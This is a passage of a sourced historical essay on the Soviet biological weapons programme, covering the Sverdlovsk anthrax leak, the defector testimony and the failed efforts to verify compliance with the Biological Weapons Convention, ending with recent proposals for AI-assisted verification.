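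By November 1986, diplomats were negotiating a chemical weapons ban that might bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites. According to Leitenberg's slides, this prompted the Politburo to discuss the biological programme and set a timetable of about 18 months for destroying the stocks and the machinery that filled weapons. It planned to keep the research and the plants, which had innocent explanations. This suggests that its members thought inspectors could find the stocks and machinery, which were the hardest to explain. The prospect of inspections therefore had some effect, but it would not have ended the programme.

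### Deceiving the leadership

The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat missed the timetable and repeatedly asked for extensions, and the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. In his 2006 account, Zilinskas mentions a 1987 decree by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that gradually reduced the programme, and the Health Ministry withdrew from offensive work fairly quickly. But Leitenberg found that advanced research never stopped and production continued.

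Leitenberg told Congress that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Even under Brezhnev, military intelligence often gave the General Staff inflated figures for American forces, which the staff passed to the Politburo to win money for new weapons. Smirnov could follow the same practice when he argued that the Americans were still making germ weapons.

Secrecy made such claims difficult to challenge. Central Committee papers referred to the programme only as "Special Problems". According to Leitenberg's slides, by 1990 only four men at the top, including Gorbachev, knew everything about it. Yet a report written for Gorbachev that year contained false information. He knew that an illegal programme existed, so the deception does not excuse his denials to Western leaders.

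In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners at length about strategy and weapons. The words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two resulting volumes. Some planners may have been keeping a secret, but Zilinskas thinks very few people in the General Staff knew about the programme when the government decided to expand it.

This weakens a treaty that depends on consultation. A Soviet diplomat answering a query under Article V might have sincerely denied a violation, but his denial would have meant little if he had never seen the evidence. Even a leader who wanted to comply with the treaty would have had to rely on reports from the officials who were breaking it.

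### How much of this is certain

Nobody outside Russia has seen the military's records of the programme. According to CISSM, the main history, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas published in 2012 with Jens Kuhn, draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents. Most of the people who talked came from Biopreparat. They knew their own institutes well but lacked the clearance to learn why the leaders had made their decisions or how the army meant to use the weapons. The officers who knew have said nothing or denied that the programme was offensive.

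In *Book Review*, Carus (2014) praises that history as the most detailed single account but points to large gaps. The book has nothing on the Agriculture Ministry's programme or the intelligence services' laboratories, and it can describe only two actual weapons, a small bomb and an aircraft sprayer. Carus finds it hard to believe that so large a programme produced so little, and he may be right that other weapons remain secret. The scientists and the arms industry may also have kept expanding a programme for which the army never found much use, a possibility Leitenberg's slides raise too.

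Alibek is the most important and most disputed witness. He held a higher post in Biopreparat than any other defector, and much of what he says about its structure fits what Pasechnik and others reported. His most alarming claim is that officers told him in 1988 of a decision to put germ weapons on SS-18 missiles, which could reach American cities. He says nobody had considered using those missiles for this before.

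Leitenberg rejects this account in his slides. He writes that the claim was absent from Alibek's debriefings, that American intelligence does not believe such a weapon existed, and that work on an SS-18 warhead began in the 1970s and stalled. Both sides therefore accept that people worked on such a weapon, but they disagree about whether the Soviet Union had one. Without long-range missiles, the known weapons could not have reached the continental United States except Alaska, and the likely targets would have been in Europe and China.

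Alibek also had reasons to stress the danger. By 1999 he was chief scientist at an American company, Hadron, and was urging Congress and the public to take biological defence more seriously. His account could still be true, but his statements about Biopreparat, where he worked for 17 years, deserve more trust than those about how the army planned to use the organisation's products.

Accounts of the programme's civilian side are more reliable because outsiders could eventually check them. In the years after the Soviet Union collapsed, foreigners gained access to Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites through American and European programmes that paid to convert the sites to peaceful work. The three military institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

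## What the West suspected and how it found out, 1975–1990

For most of the convention's first fifteen years, Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating it. By 1979 American newspapers had reported on suspect laboratories in several Soviet cities, and US intelligence had long been suspicious of a military institute in one of them, Sverdlovsk, but none of this proved a violation. The evidence came from two events that no Western government had planned. Anthrax escaped from the Sverdlovsk institute in April 1979, and ten years later a senior scientist defected.

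### Rumours of an accident

In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with close ties to Soviet émigrés briefly reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified papers that record how American analysts reacted. A CIA report of 15 October cited an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths in Sverdlovsk that May. The agency considered a weapons accident possible but judged the evidence insufficient. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reached the same view two weeks later.

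Early in 1980 the Frankfurt paper gave more detail, reporting an explosion at a secret military installation in April 1979, a cloud of anthrax spores and about a thousand dead. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, and signs that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city. The satellites had photographed the emergency, but apparently nobody recognised it until émigrés supplied a place and a date. Even then, analysts could tell from the pictures only that something had gone wrong at a military site.

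The agencies quickly grew confident. By mid-March, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) put a "high probability" on an active biological warfare programme at the site. The committee argued that so many victims implied more of the infectious agent than any peaceful purpose required. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but finding inadequate evidence that the site was currently producing them. Keeping old stocks would also have broken the treaty, but far less seriously than running a programme.

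The committee's specialists later moved towards the State Department's position. According to an Army summary of October 1981 in Wampler and Blanton's collection, they still saw a high probability that the Soviet Union had some anthrax for use in war, but now called an active programme at Sverdlovsk only "possible". In a memorandum from about 1980, the CIA had described the evidence that a weapons agent was involved as circumstantial but "compelling".

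### The tainted-meat story

In mid-March 1980 the US embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet government what had happened in Sverdlovsk. Within days the government replied that anthrax had broken out among livestock and that people had caught the intestinal form of the disease from meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. By then, White House leaks had already made the accusation public. Some people thought the leaks ended any chance of settling the matter through diplomats, according to Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988). Washington proposed confidential talks between medical specialists, but the Soviet government kept to its story and let no foreign investigators into Sverdlovsk, a restricted military area.

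The cover story was good because much of it was true. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and a Soviet publication had recorded 35 outbreaks there between 1956 and 1968. Sheep and cattle south of the city died of it in April 1979. Soviet doctors said they had found the bacteria in meat from patients' refrigerators, and a Soviet legal journal described the trial of two people for selling meat from sick animals. Local officials also acted as if the story were true, putting up posters that warned against uninspected meat and confiscating such meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south and burning it.

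Soviet officials gave less believable explanations for why most of the dead were men. They said that the head of a household always got the largest portion of meat, and that drinking had given men ulcers and gastritis, which made them more vulnerable. The CIA listed these arguments in a 1988 report subtitled "The Deception Continues".

### Why Matthew Meselson doubted the American account

Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's administration to give up germ weapons, became the best-known critic of the American case. The CIA asked him to review the evidence in 1980, and he found that it consisted mostly of second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. None of the reports mentioned intestinal anthrax, although the American analysts believed that some of the later victims had eaten contaminated meat. Meselson thought this omission suggested that the sources were unreliable. An American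 professor who spoke fluent Russian and had been living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 also reported seeing nothing unusual.

Meselson went to Moscow in August 1986 to question four doctors who had worked on the outbreak. State Department officials complained afterwards that he had failed to pursue "tough questions". In April 1988 he arranged for three senior Soviet medical officials to speak in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists. The Soviet officials described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and said 64 of the intestinal patients had died. They also showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines.

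Meselson called this account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks, such as one in 1927 that killed 27 people in Yaroslavl, probably through infected sausage. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

He was wrong, but his mistake was understandable. As he pointed out, doctors can hardly tell inhaled anthrax from swallowed anthrax by the symptoms alone, so second-hand descriptions of sick people could not settle the question. But his best evidence came from officials of the government under suspicion, who had chosen what to show him. He kept asking to visit the city, which was necessary to find out where the victims had been. Bad meat makes people ill wherever they eat it, whereas a cloud of spores infects people downwind.

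Scientists also helped the Soviet story by underestimating how long inhaled anthrax can take to cause illness. They believed, from very limited human data, that symptoms appeared within two to six days, but new patients kept falling ill for nearly six weeks. On that belief, a single cloud in early April could not explain the cases in May. Soviet doctors attributed those cases to contaminated meat, and American analysts added meat to their own theory as a second route of infection. But experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, with illness beginning as late as 90 days after exposure, so the cloud alone could have explained the May cases.

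### "Yellow rain" and the credibility of the accusers

During the same years the United States made a second, more serious accusation. In a February 1982 estimate, the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had developed trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce, and had helped Lao and Vietnamese forces turn them into weapons. The estimate attributed thousands of deaths in Southeast Asia since 1976 to chemical and toxin attacks. People called the supposed poison "yellow rain". Wampler and Blanton write that the charge eventually proved unsubstantiated, partly through investigations in which Meselson took part.

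American officials had linked the two accusations. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for the public, opened with the toxin charges and then presented the case on Sverdlovsk. Critics therefore rejected both together. The Federation of American Scientists published Meselson's 1988 article in its journal, with an introduction that called the evidence for the two allegations "largely discredited".

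Most of the intelligence on Sverdlovsk was secret, so outsiders could not weigh it themselves and had to decide how far to trust the agencies. The failure of the yellow-rain charge was not evidence about Sverdlovsk, but it was a fair reason to trust the agencies less, because they had made a bad error on a similar subject. British intelligence faced similar doubts. Dr. Christopher Davis, a former member of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, recalled in an interview for the American television programme *Frontline* that academics poured a lot of "cold water" on such claims. By the mid-to-late 1980s Davis and his colleagues firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret programme, but they could not substantiate it.

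They and the Americans were right about that, but they missed its scale. The DIA's 1986 booklet identified military production sites and the test island in the Aral Sea. It noted that the Soviet government had made biotechnology a top priority in 1974 and that the Defence Ministry was using the new methods to develop weapons. But its chapter on who ran the programme described the army's Chemical Troops and did not mention Biopreparat. The analysts had noticed that the civilian industry was growing but had not, at least in public, identified the weapons organisation inside it. The DIA also conceded that peaceful and military research on disease were "virtually indistinguishable", which helps explain the omission.

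Diplomacy added little information. According to a State Department (1988) cable, a Soviet official mentioned at a 1986 conference of the treaty's members that there was a report on the outbreak, and the US embassy asked for a copy and received two and a half pages. In May 1989, a decade after the accident, the State Department was still asking Moscow to clarify what the Sverdlovsk facility did.

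### Mapping the victims against the wind

Foreign scientists reached the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, was by then Russia's president. In February 1992 he told President George Bush privately that the American accusations were correct, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Other Russian officials continued to deny it.

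*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, *Science*, 1994) reported on two visits to the city, in June 1992 and August 1993. The team included Olga Yampolskaya, one of the doctors Meselson had questioned in Moscow. Local officials said the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources, including an official list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up from KGB records to compensate families. The researchers checked the list against gravestones and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead.

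Most accounts give the death toll as at least 68, the number on that list. Meselson and colleagues counted 66. They left out three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man whom the pathologists had examined. They also documented 11 survivors.

They then worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They had both home and work addresses for 66 of the 77. Of these, 60 had worked, lived or attended military classes in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Beyond the city, animals had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away.

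Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere made it possible to date the release, because they had attended classes for army reservists at Compound 32, a base just south of Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that, between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings. Anthrax spores had therefore escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April, and the wind had carried them over the southern districts and the villages beyond.

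Contaminated meat is unlikely to have produced this pattern. Russian pathologists who performed the autopsies in 1979 had also concluded that the dead had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the result was "definitive proof".

The American agencies had been right about the source, but some of their evidence was poor. The CIA had cited the almost exclusive use of military forces to deal with the outbreak, whereas Meselson and colleagues found that civilians ran the medical response and that soldiers took little or no part. The DIA had written of a probable explosion, but people from the Soviet programme later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent at the anthrax production plant.

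### How much escaped, and what that proves

Meselson and colleagues estimated the size of the release from a workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where workers made ceramic pipes and about 2% of them died. They needed two numbers. One was the dose that would kill 2% of people. The other was the share of the released spores that a worker at that distance would have breathed in. Their model of how the cloud spread gave a share of roughly one spore in 440 million, so that:

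spores released ≈ spores inhaled per worker × 440 million

Estimates of the release vary because the lethal dose is uncertain. If 8,000 spores kill half of those who inhale them, and people vary widely in susceptibility, nine spores are enough to kill 2%. The release would then have been about 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. If the dose that kills half is 45,000 spores and everyone is equally susceptible, killing 2% takes about 1,300 spores, and the release would have been some 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

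The DIA's 1986 figure was up to 10 kilograms, at least ten thousand times more. William Patrick, who had spent over 30 years on biological weapons research at Fort Detrick, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's estimate. The argument is difficult to settle because no one has measured the dose in any human case of anthrax. *Physiological Responses to a Single Low-Dose of Bacillus anthracis Spores* reports no technical consensus on how risk rises with dose. The death toll is also somewhat uncertain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives estimates from 66 to as many as a thousand, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records. Still, the smaller estimate of the release is based on deaths that researchers have documented by name, while the DIA relied partly on reports of 1,000 or more cases, for which nobody has found comparable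 evidence.

The quantity mattered because people on both sides used it to infer what Compound 19 was for. The DIA estimated that an accident in ordinary laboratory work might release between a milligram and a few grams, and an accident in a production plant between 50 grams and 300 kilograms. A release of less than a gram could therefore have come from vaccine research, which the treaty allowed. But a large plant can also have a small leak, so even an exact count of the escaped spores would not show how many Compound 19 held.

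Meselson and colleagues claimed to have found the source of the outbreak but left open what the staff of Compound 19 had been doing there. Military officials maintained that the staff had been working on vaccines. In a 1998 interview, General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Russian defence ministry said that the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax in 1979. He acknowledged that a workshop there had once built copies of American germ bombs, but said the purpose was to learn what an attack would look like. The evidence that the site made anthrax for weapons comes from people with inside knowledge, including Yeltsin and Alibek. Alibek described production there as industrial.

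### Vladimir Pasechnik's defection

Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989 while on a business trip to France. His debriefing took months. Davis, who took part in it, told Frontline that British intelligence had already known "quite a lot of the bones" of the Soviet programme but little about the weapons.

Davis recalled that his heart sank when he read the first message about what Pasechnik was saying. Western analysts had been debating whether any Soviet germ weapons were tactical, for use on the battlefield, or strategic, for use against an enemy's homeland to decide a war. Pasechnik said that a large part of the programme was strategic, and he described a network of secret laboratories that had been at work since the early 1970s. *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, his obituary in The Irish Times, lists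 anthrax, plague, smallpox, Ebola and Marburg virus among the diseases the laboratories studied. Leitenberg's doubts about the SS-18 warhead are a reason for caution about the claim that much of the programme was strategic.

His testimony supplied information that better satellites would not have. Satellites had found buildings, and the accident had shown that one of them contained anthrax that could drift for kilometres and kill. Neither revealed the purpose of the work, on which the treaty's ban depends, and the accident, at a single military institute, gave no sign that dozens of civilian ones were involved. Pasechnik could report on both from the inside.

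He was still a single witness, and the agencies had made mistakes before by trusting what people told them. But he was more credible than the earlier sources because he spoke from direct experience and his account fitted the outline British analysts had already drawn.

### The protest, and the decision to keep lying

The British quickly shared what they had learned with the United States. Bush did not mention it when he met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989. The future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power were more pressing.

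Soviet officials had meanwhile realised how much Pasechnik could reveal. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translated records of their discussions from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a member of the Central Committee's staff. A memorandum of 19 December 1989 records a high-level decision to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk outbreak to natural causes, though it contains a hint that the military compound may have been involved.

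On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution proposing to tell the West that the accident was under investigation and to exchange some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He insisted that no accident had occurred at the compound and argued that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The next day the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the language as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had no right to disclose information about biological weapons even to the officials who were sent the draft.

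Yazov's objection shows how the original lie limited later choices. The Soviet Union had told the world in 1975 that it had nothing to destroy, so even a partial admission in 1990 would have exposed fifteen years of false statements.

By April 1990 Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had authorised a formal protest. Their ambassadors in Moscow, Jack Matlock and Sir Rodric Braithwaite, delivered it on 14 May to Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister. They told him they had information about a large secret biological weapons programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter describing the programme, as Gorbachev had requested. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and takes it as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to foreigners. He is more cautious than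 Leitenberg about how much Gorbachev knew, and says only that the letter shows Gorbachev learned some details that day.

Two days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, on the drive to a monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed one of the three military germ-weapons institutes. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true, but would check. According to the Katayev papers, he was among the officials who knew about the concealment and discussed it.

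All this took place in private. Bush and Gorbachev discussed the subject alone at Camp David on 2 June. In January 1993 the British government was still declining to publish its exchanges with Moscow (Hansard, 1993). That month The Spectator (1993) named Pasechnik, which it said no British publication had done before. Keeping the matter private may have made it easier for Soviet leaders to change course without humiliation, but it also meant that the convention's other members did not see the best evidence that one of its founders was violating it.

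Baker gave Shevardnadze a further paper in July. At the end of that month, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's reply, which he would give Baker in August. Their talking points included the statement "We have no biological weapons" and a denial of any current activity in breach of the convention. To support the denial, Shevardnadze was to offer visits to every biological facility named in the American memorandum and invite American scientists to work there. After long negotiations, the first British and American team arrived in January 1991.

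## Attempts to add inspections after the Soviet violation, 1991–2026

The first Western team to see inside Biopreparat arrived in January 1991. *The Trilateral Agreement* (David Kelly, 2002) gives the fullest first-hand account of that visit and the later ones. Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in all of them. The official reports were still secret when he wrote, so outsiders have had to rely heavily on his judgment of what the teams saw.

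### Four institutes in January 1991

Before anyone could travel, the two sides had to agree on the number of sites, the length of each visit, the boundaries of each site and the visitors' vaccinations. Kelly believes these negotiations gave the Soviet staff time to clean up and prepare their cover stories. The team went to four institutes that Pasechnik had known well, at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad.

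At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some chambers for testing aerosols (clouds of fine particles or droplets). They also resisted a close look at a chamber built to withstand explosions. At the Vector virus institute in Koltsovo, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that test chambers were for agricultural projects and that milling machines were for grinding salt.

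A germ weapon must release microbes in particles small enough to inhale, and an explosive test chamber shows whether the microbes survive the blast. Vaccine makers have little use for such a chamber. But scientists who test masks and detectors also need aerosol chambers, and the US Army had some at Fort Detrick. The false explanations were more suspicious than the equipment, although an official who refuses access may be protecting a lawful defence secret. Because the visitors could not examine documents and the two sides argued over whether they could take samples, the visitors left more suspicious but without proof.

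Alibek, who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, confirmed after he emigrated that the hosts had deceived the visitors. The West had again needed an insider to interpret what it had seen.

In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas it saw derelict machinery for filling weapons, and at Dugway in Utah it saw test grids that still worked. The Soviet side claimed that the United States was keeping its old weapons programme in reserve. Kelly dismisses this as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. The Soviet Union itself relied on reserve plants, so the idea was not absurd, but the ruined state of the American production equipment counted against it.

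### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement

The Soviet Union dissolved that month, and Russia took over its obligations under the convention. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, an admission that went well beyond blaming the military for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He also gave up the right to retaliate with biological weapons, which Moscow had reserved under the Geneva Protocol. Kelly credits the visits and the diplomacy around them with influencing both decisions. If he is right, the visits helped bring about the admission even though they proved nothing conclusively.

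The confession covered past work, and Western governments doubted that the work had stopped. In August 1992, after defectors supplied more information, Britain and the United States protested again, this time about the former Leningrad institute. British, American and Russian officials met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September, and their governments issued the Trilateral Statement on 14 September.

In the statement, Russia said that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its test site. It also said it had cut the staff of its military biological programmes by 50% and their research funding by 30%. But the statement included no starting figures, so outsiders could not tell how many staff remained.

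Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It also invited British and American observers to a Russian inquiry into the institute in St Petersburg, formerly Leningrad. The inquiry met for four days in November 1992. According to Kelly, the foreign observers asked the questions while the Russian academics who were supposed to be investigating watched. The academics concluded that nothing improper was going on there, and the observers left frustrated.

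### The visits of 1993 and 1994

British and American teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, then Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. They gave 24 hours' notice, or sometimes a weekend's. Kelly considered this close to no notice, given the travel involved, but the Russian sites were clearly ready for the teams.

The teams had a more serious problem deciding what counted as a "site". The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to examine. Russia drew the boundaries by which legal body occupied each building, regardless of the activity next door. The agreement allowed only four sites in the round, and Russia would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up a visit somewhere else. Under such a rule, a government can keep almost any building out of an inspection by assigning it to a separate legal body.

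At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams still found evidence that supported the accusations: large production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, safety systems far stronger than the current work needed, and space for weapons-filling lines. This fitted the defectors' accounts of reserve plants. The visits did not produce a "smoking gun", but Kelly concluded that they confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites they covered and provided evidence that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty between 1975 and 1991.

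The buildings were better evidence of past work than of current work, because a plant designed for weapons remains suspicious for decades even if its staff have changed what they do. At Obolensk, workers had dismantled some equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk had moved to other uses. Kelly could not tell how much the visits had contributed to these changes, and Russia's economic collapse was also forcing institutes to find paying customers. Western analysts came to disagree widely about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

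### How reciprocity and the military sites ended the talks

Gorbachev's original invitation had no conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected visits in return. Kelly thinks this reciprocity made it easier for institute directors to admit foreigners and kept the process going. Reciprocity also turned an investigation of one country's violation into an exchange between supposed equals, in which Moscow could answer each accusation with one of its own.

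The return visits caused lasting trouble in the United States. In February and early March 1994, Russian teams visited a government animal-disease centre and two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer. One of the Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana, was a germ-weapons plant from the Second World War that had long been falling apart. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and admitted the visitors only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits had probably not harmed the company's business, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry.

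Evans Medical, a British company in Liverpool, fared better. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax because it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With help from government advisers, the company gave the visitors a good deal of access and, in Kelly's view, showed that it had never done banned work. This suggests that preparation can reduce the risk to trade secrets, though one successful visit is little evidence about an entire industry.

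The Trilateral Statement promised access only to non-military sites, which made Russia's military institutes harder to inspect. Kelly thought Biopreparat was at the edge of the weapons programme and the military at its centre, which would mean the visits had missed the most important places. The three governments tried to write "rules of the road" for visits to military sites. The proposed rules limited visits to two days and let the host exclude parts of a location. They also required both sides to agree on a visit's objectives, which would have made a challenge inspection almost impossible.

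The British, Americans and Russians discussed the rules in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that autumn. Kelly dates the Moscow meeting to October, but a minister told the UK Parliament in 1999 that it was in September. In London, the British and Americans gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes, and the Russians offered nothing in return. The Russians gave a presentation in Moscow, but it fell far short of what the others expected.

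The three sides also failed to agree on access to sites outside their own territories. This mattered because some of the Soviet programme was now outside Russia. The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, for example, was in independent Kazakhstan.

The talks never formally ended. The three sides met again in October 1995 and had a new disagreement, over sites that had been active before 1975. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not reply. Russia had refused to give a full account or open its military sites, but Kelly also blames a shared lack of will. Biological weapons competed for attention with other disputes with Russia that Western governments thought they were more likely to resolve.

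### From an expert study to a draft protocol

The other members of the convention had no part in these visits and were trying to give the treaty its own way to check compliance. In 1991 they set up VEREX, a group of government experts that met in 1992 and 1993 to study possible verification measures. In September 1994 a special conference created a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, to draft a legally binding agreement.

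The group's mandate called for measures that were reliable, cost-effective and "as non-intrusive as possible". The trilateral visits had already shown that these aims were hard to combine, since every limit on access made the findings less reliable.

By 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had produced the text of a compromise protocol to add to the treaty. Its basic structure came from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections. Governments would have declared the facilities most relevant to the ban, allowed visits to them and accepted investigations of suspected violations.

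### The American rejection and the reply to it

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He argued that inspection methods that worked for other weapons could not work for biological ones. He said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance or deter a government that wanted the weapons, and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

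The experience in Russia supports much of the argument about detection. Those teams knew which institutes to visit and had a defector's description of what went on inside, yet they could not establish whether the work had stopped. Inspectors under the protocol would often have known less. Kelly expected that no existing verification procedure could determine whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons.

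The argument about secrets also had merit, but it protected government defence projects as well as drug companies. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes three secret American defence projects that the *New York Times* revealed on 4 September 2001. Government researchers had built and tested a model of a Soviet anthrax bomb, built a mock germ factory, and planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax said to resist vaccines. The Pentagon said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but some experts disagreed. A Russian general had given much the same explanation for the copies of American germ bombs once made at Sverdlovsk. The American explanation may well be true, but an inspector who found the model bomb would have had to judge its purpose, just as the visitors to Obolensk had to judge the purpose of the explosive chamber.

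Supporters of the protocol replied that Mahley was asking too much of it. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024), two University of Bradford academics recall their colleagues' argument that the protocol was never meant to prove compliance. Declarations and visits would instead reveal more about each country's facilities and build confidence over the years. Dando and Whitby took part in the campaign for the protocol, so they are not neutral, but the argument is sound as far as it goes, because inspections that offer little reassurance can still make cheating harder.

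A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a government would gain B from a secret programme and lose C if others exposed it, and inspectors have a chance d of exposing it. If the government cares only about the expected result, inspections deter it when:

d × C > B

With d = 0.1, inspections would deter a state only if exposure would hurt it more than ten times as much as the programme would benefit it. That is quite possible for a weapon of doubtful military value. Yet a clean result from the same inspectors would lower the estimated probability of cheating only from 30% to about 28%. Mahley could therefore have been right that the protocol would provide little confidence but wrong that it would deter nobody.

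Soviet behaviour offers some evidence for deterrence, because the prospect of chemical weapons inspections had prompted the Politburo's 1986 plan to destroy its germ-weapon stocks. But the plan spared the research and the reserve plants, so the Politburo was preparing to hide the programme better rather than give it up. The penalty for exposure was also low in practice. When Britain and the United States learned the truth in 1989, they complained in private and imposed no public penalty. Better inspections would have raised the chance of detection (d), but the penalty for exposure (C) depended on what other governments were prepared to do.

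In 2010 Mahley wrote that the protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders, and that government agencies had identified flaws in other countries' proposals but had not tried to devise better ones. Kelly adds that the drug industry's anger over the 1994 visits contributed to the rejection. Both points suggest that the US government had not shown that a workable system was impossible, though they do not refute the American criticisms.

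China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya and Pakistan were also obstacles, as they had been resisting the move to Tóth's compromise text. According to Rissanen, they became some of the keenest supporters of further negotiation after the United States walked away. Some of them may never have had to decide whether to accept inspectors.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States that autumn did not change the American government's position. At a conference of the convention's members in November, the American official John Bolton accused four of them, Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya, of running secret germ-weapons programmes. The United States proposed investigating suspicious disease outbreaks, but not suspect facilities. On 7 December, less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the United States demanded an end to the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference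 broke up without agreement, and for two decades the members made no real progress on verification.

### The working group and the AI proposal

The American position softened at the 2022 review conference, where the US delegation said it was willing to explore "possible verification measures". Members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics included compliance and verification, and it could consider legally binding measures.

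Some expert advisers no longer seek a simple verdict on whether a country complies. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, propose grading countries on a scale that separates deliberate violations from a lack of money or trained staff. The scale would help with countries that cannot afford to supervise their laboratories, but it would help less with a case like Russia's, where the dispute is about what a capable government has chosen to hide.

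In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests some realistic uses. Software could compare members' annual reports with scientific papers, budgets and purchasing records, and might flag a laboratory that had suddenly stopped publishing or had begun buying unusual equipment. Human analysts would then decide whether to raise the matter through the treaty's consultation procedure.

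Such a system would depend on what governments disclose. In 2025 only 113 of the treaty's 189 members filed the annual reports, and 74 of those restricted access to theirs, which left 39 public reports. The software would find most of its anomalies in open countries because they publish more. It would probably have added little in the Soviet case, because Western analysts had noticed the growth of biotechnology without it but did not know what was happening inside the institutes.

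Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, describe ideas for using AI to detect weapons programmes or support verification as "largely untested". They see more immediate promise in modest tasks, such as helping a government find inconsistencies in its own reports before it files them.

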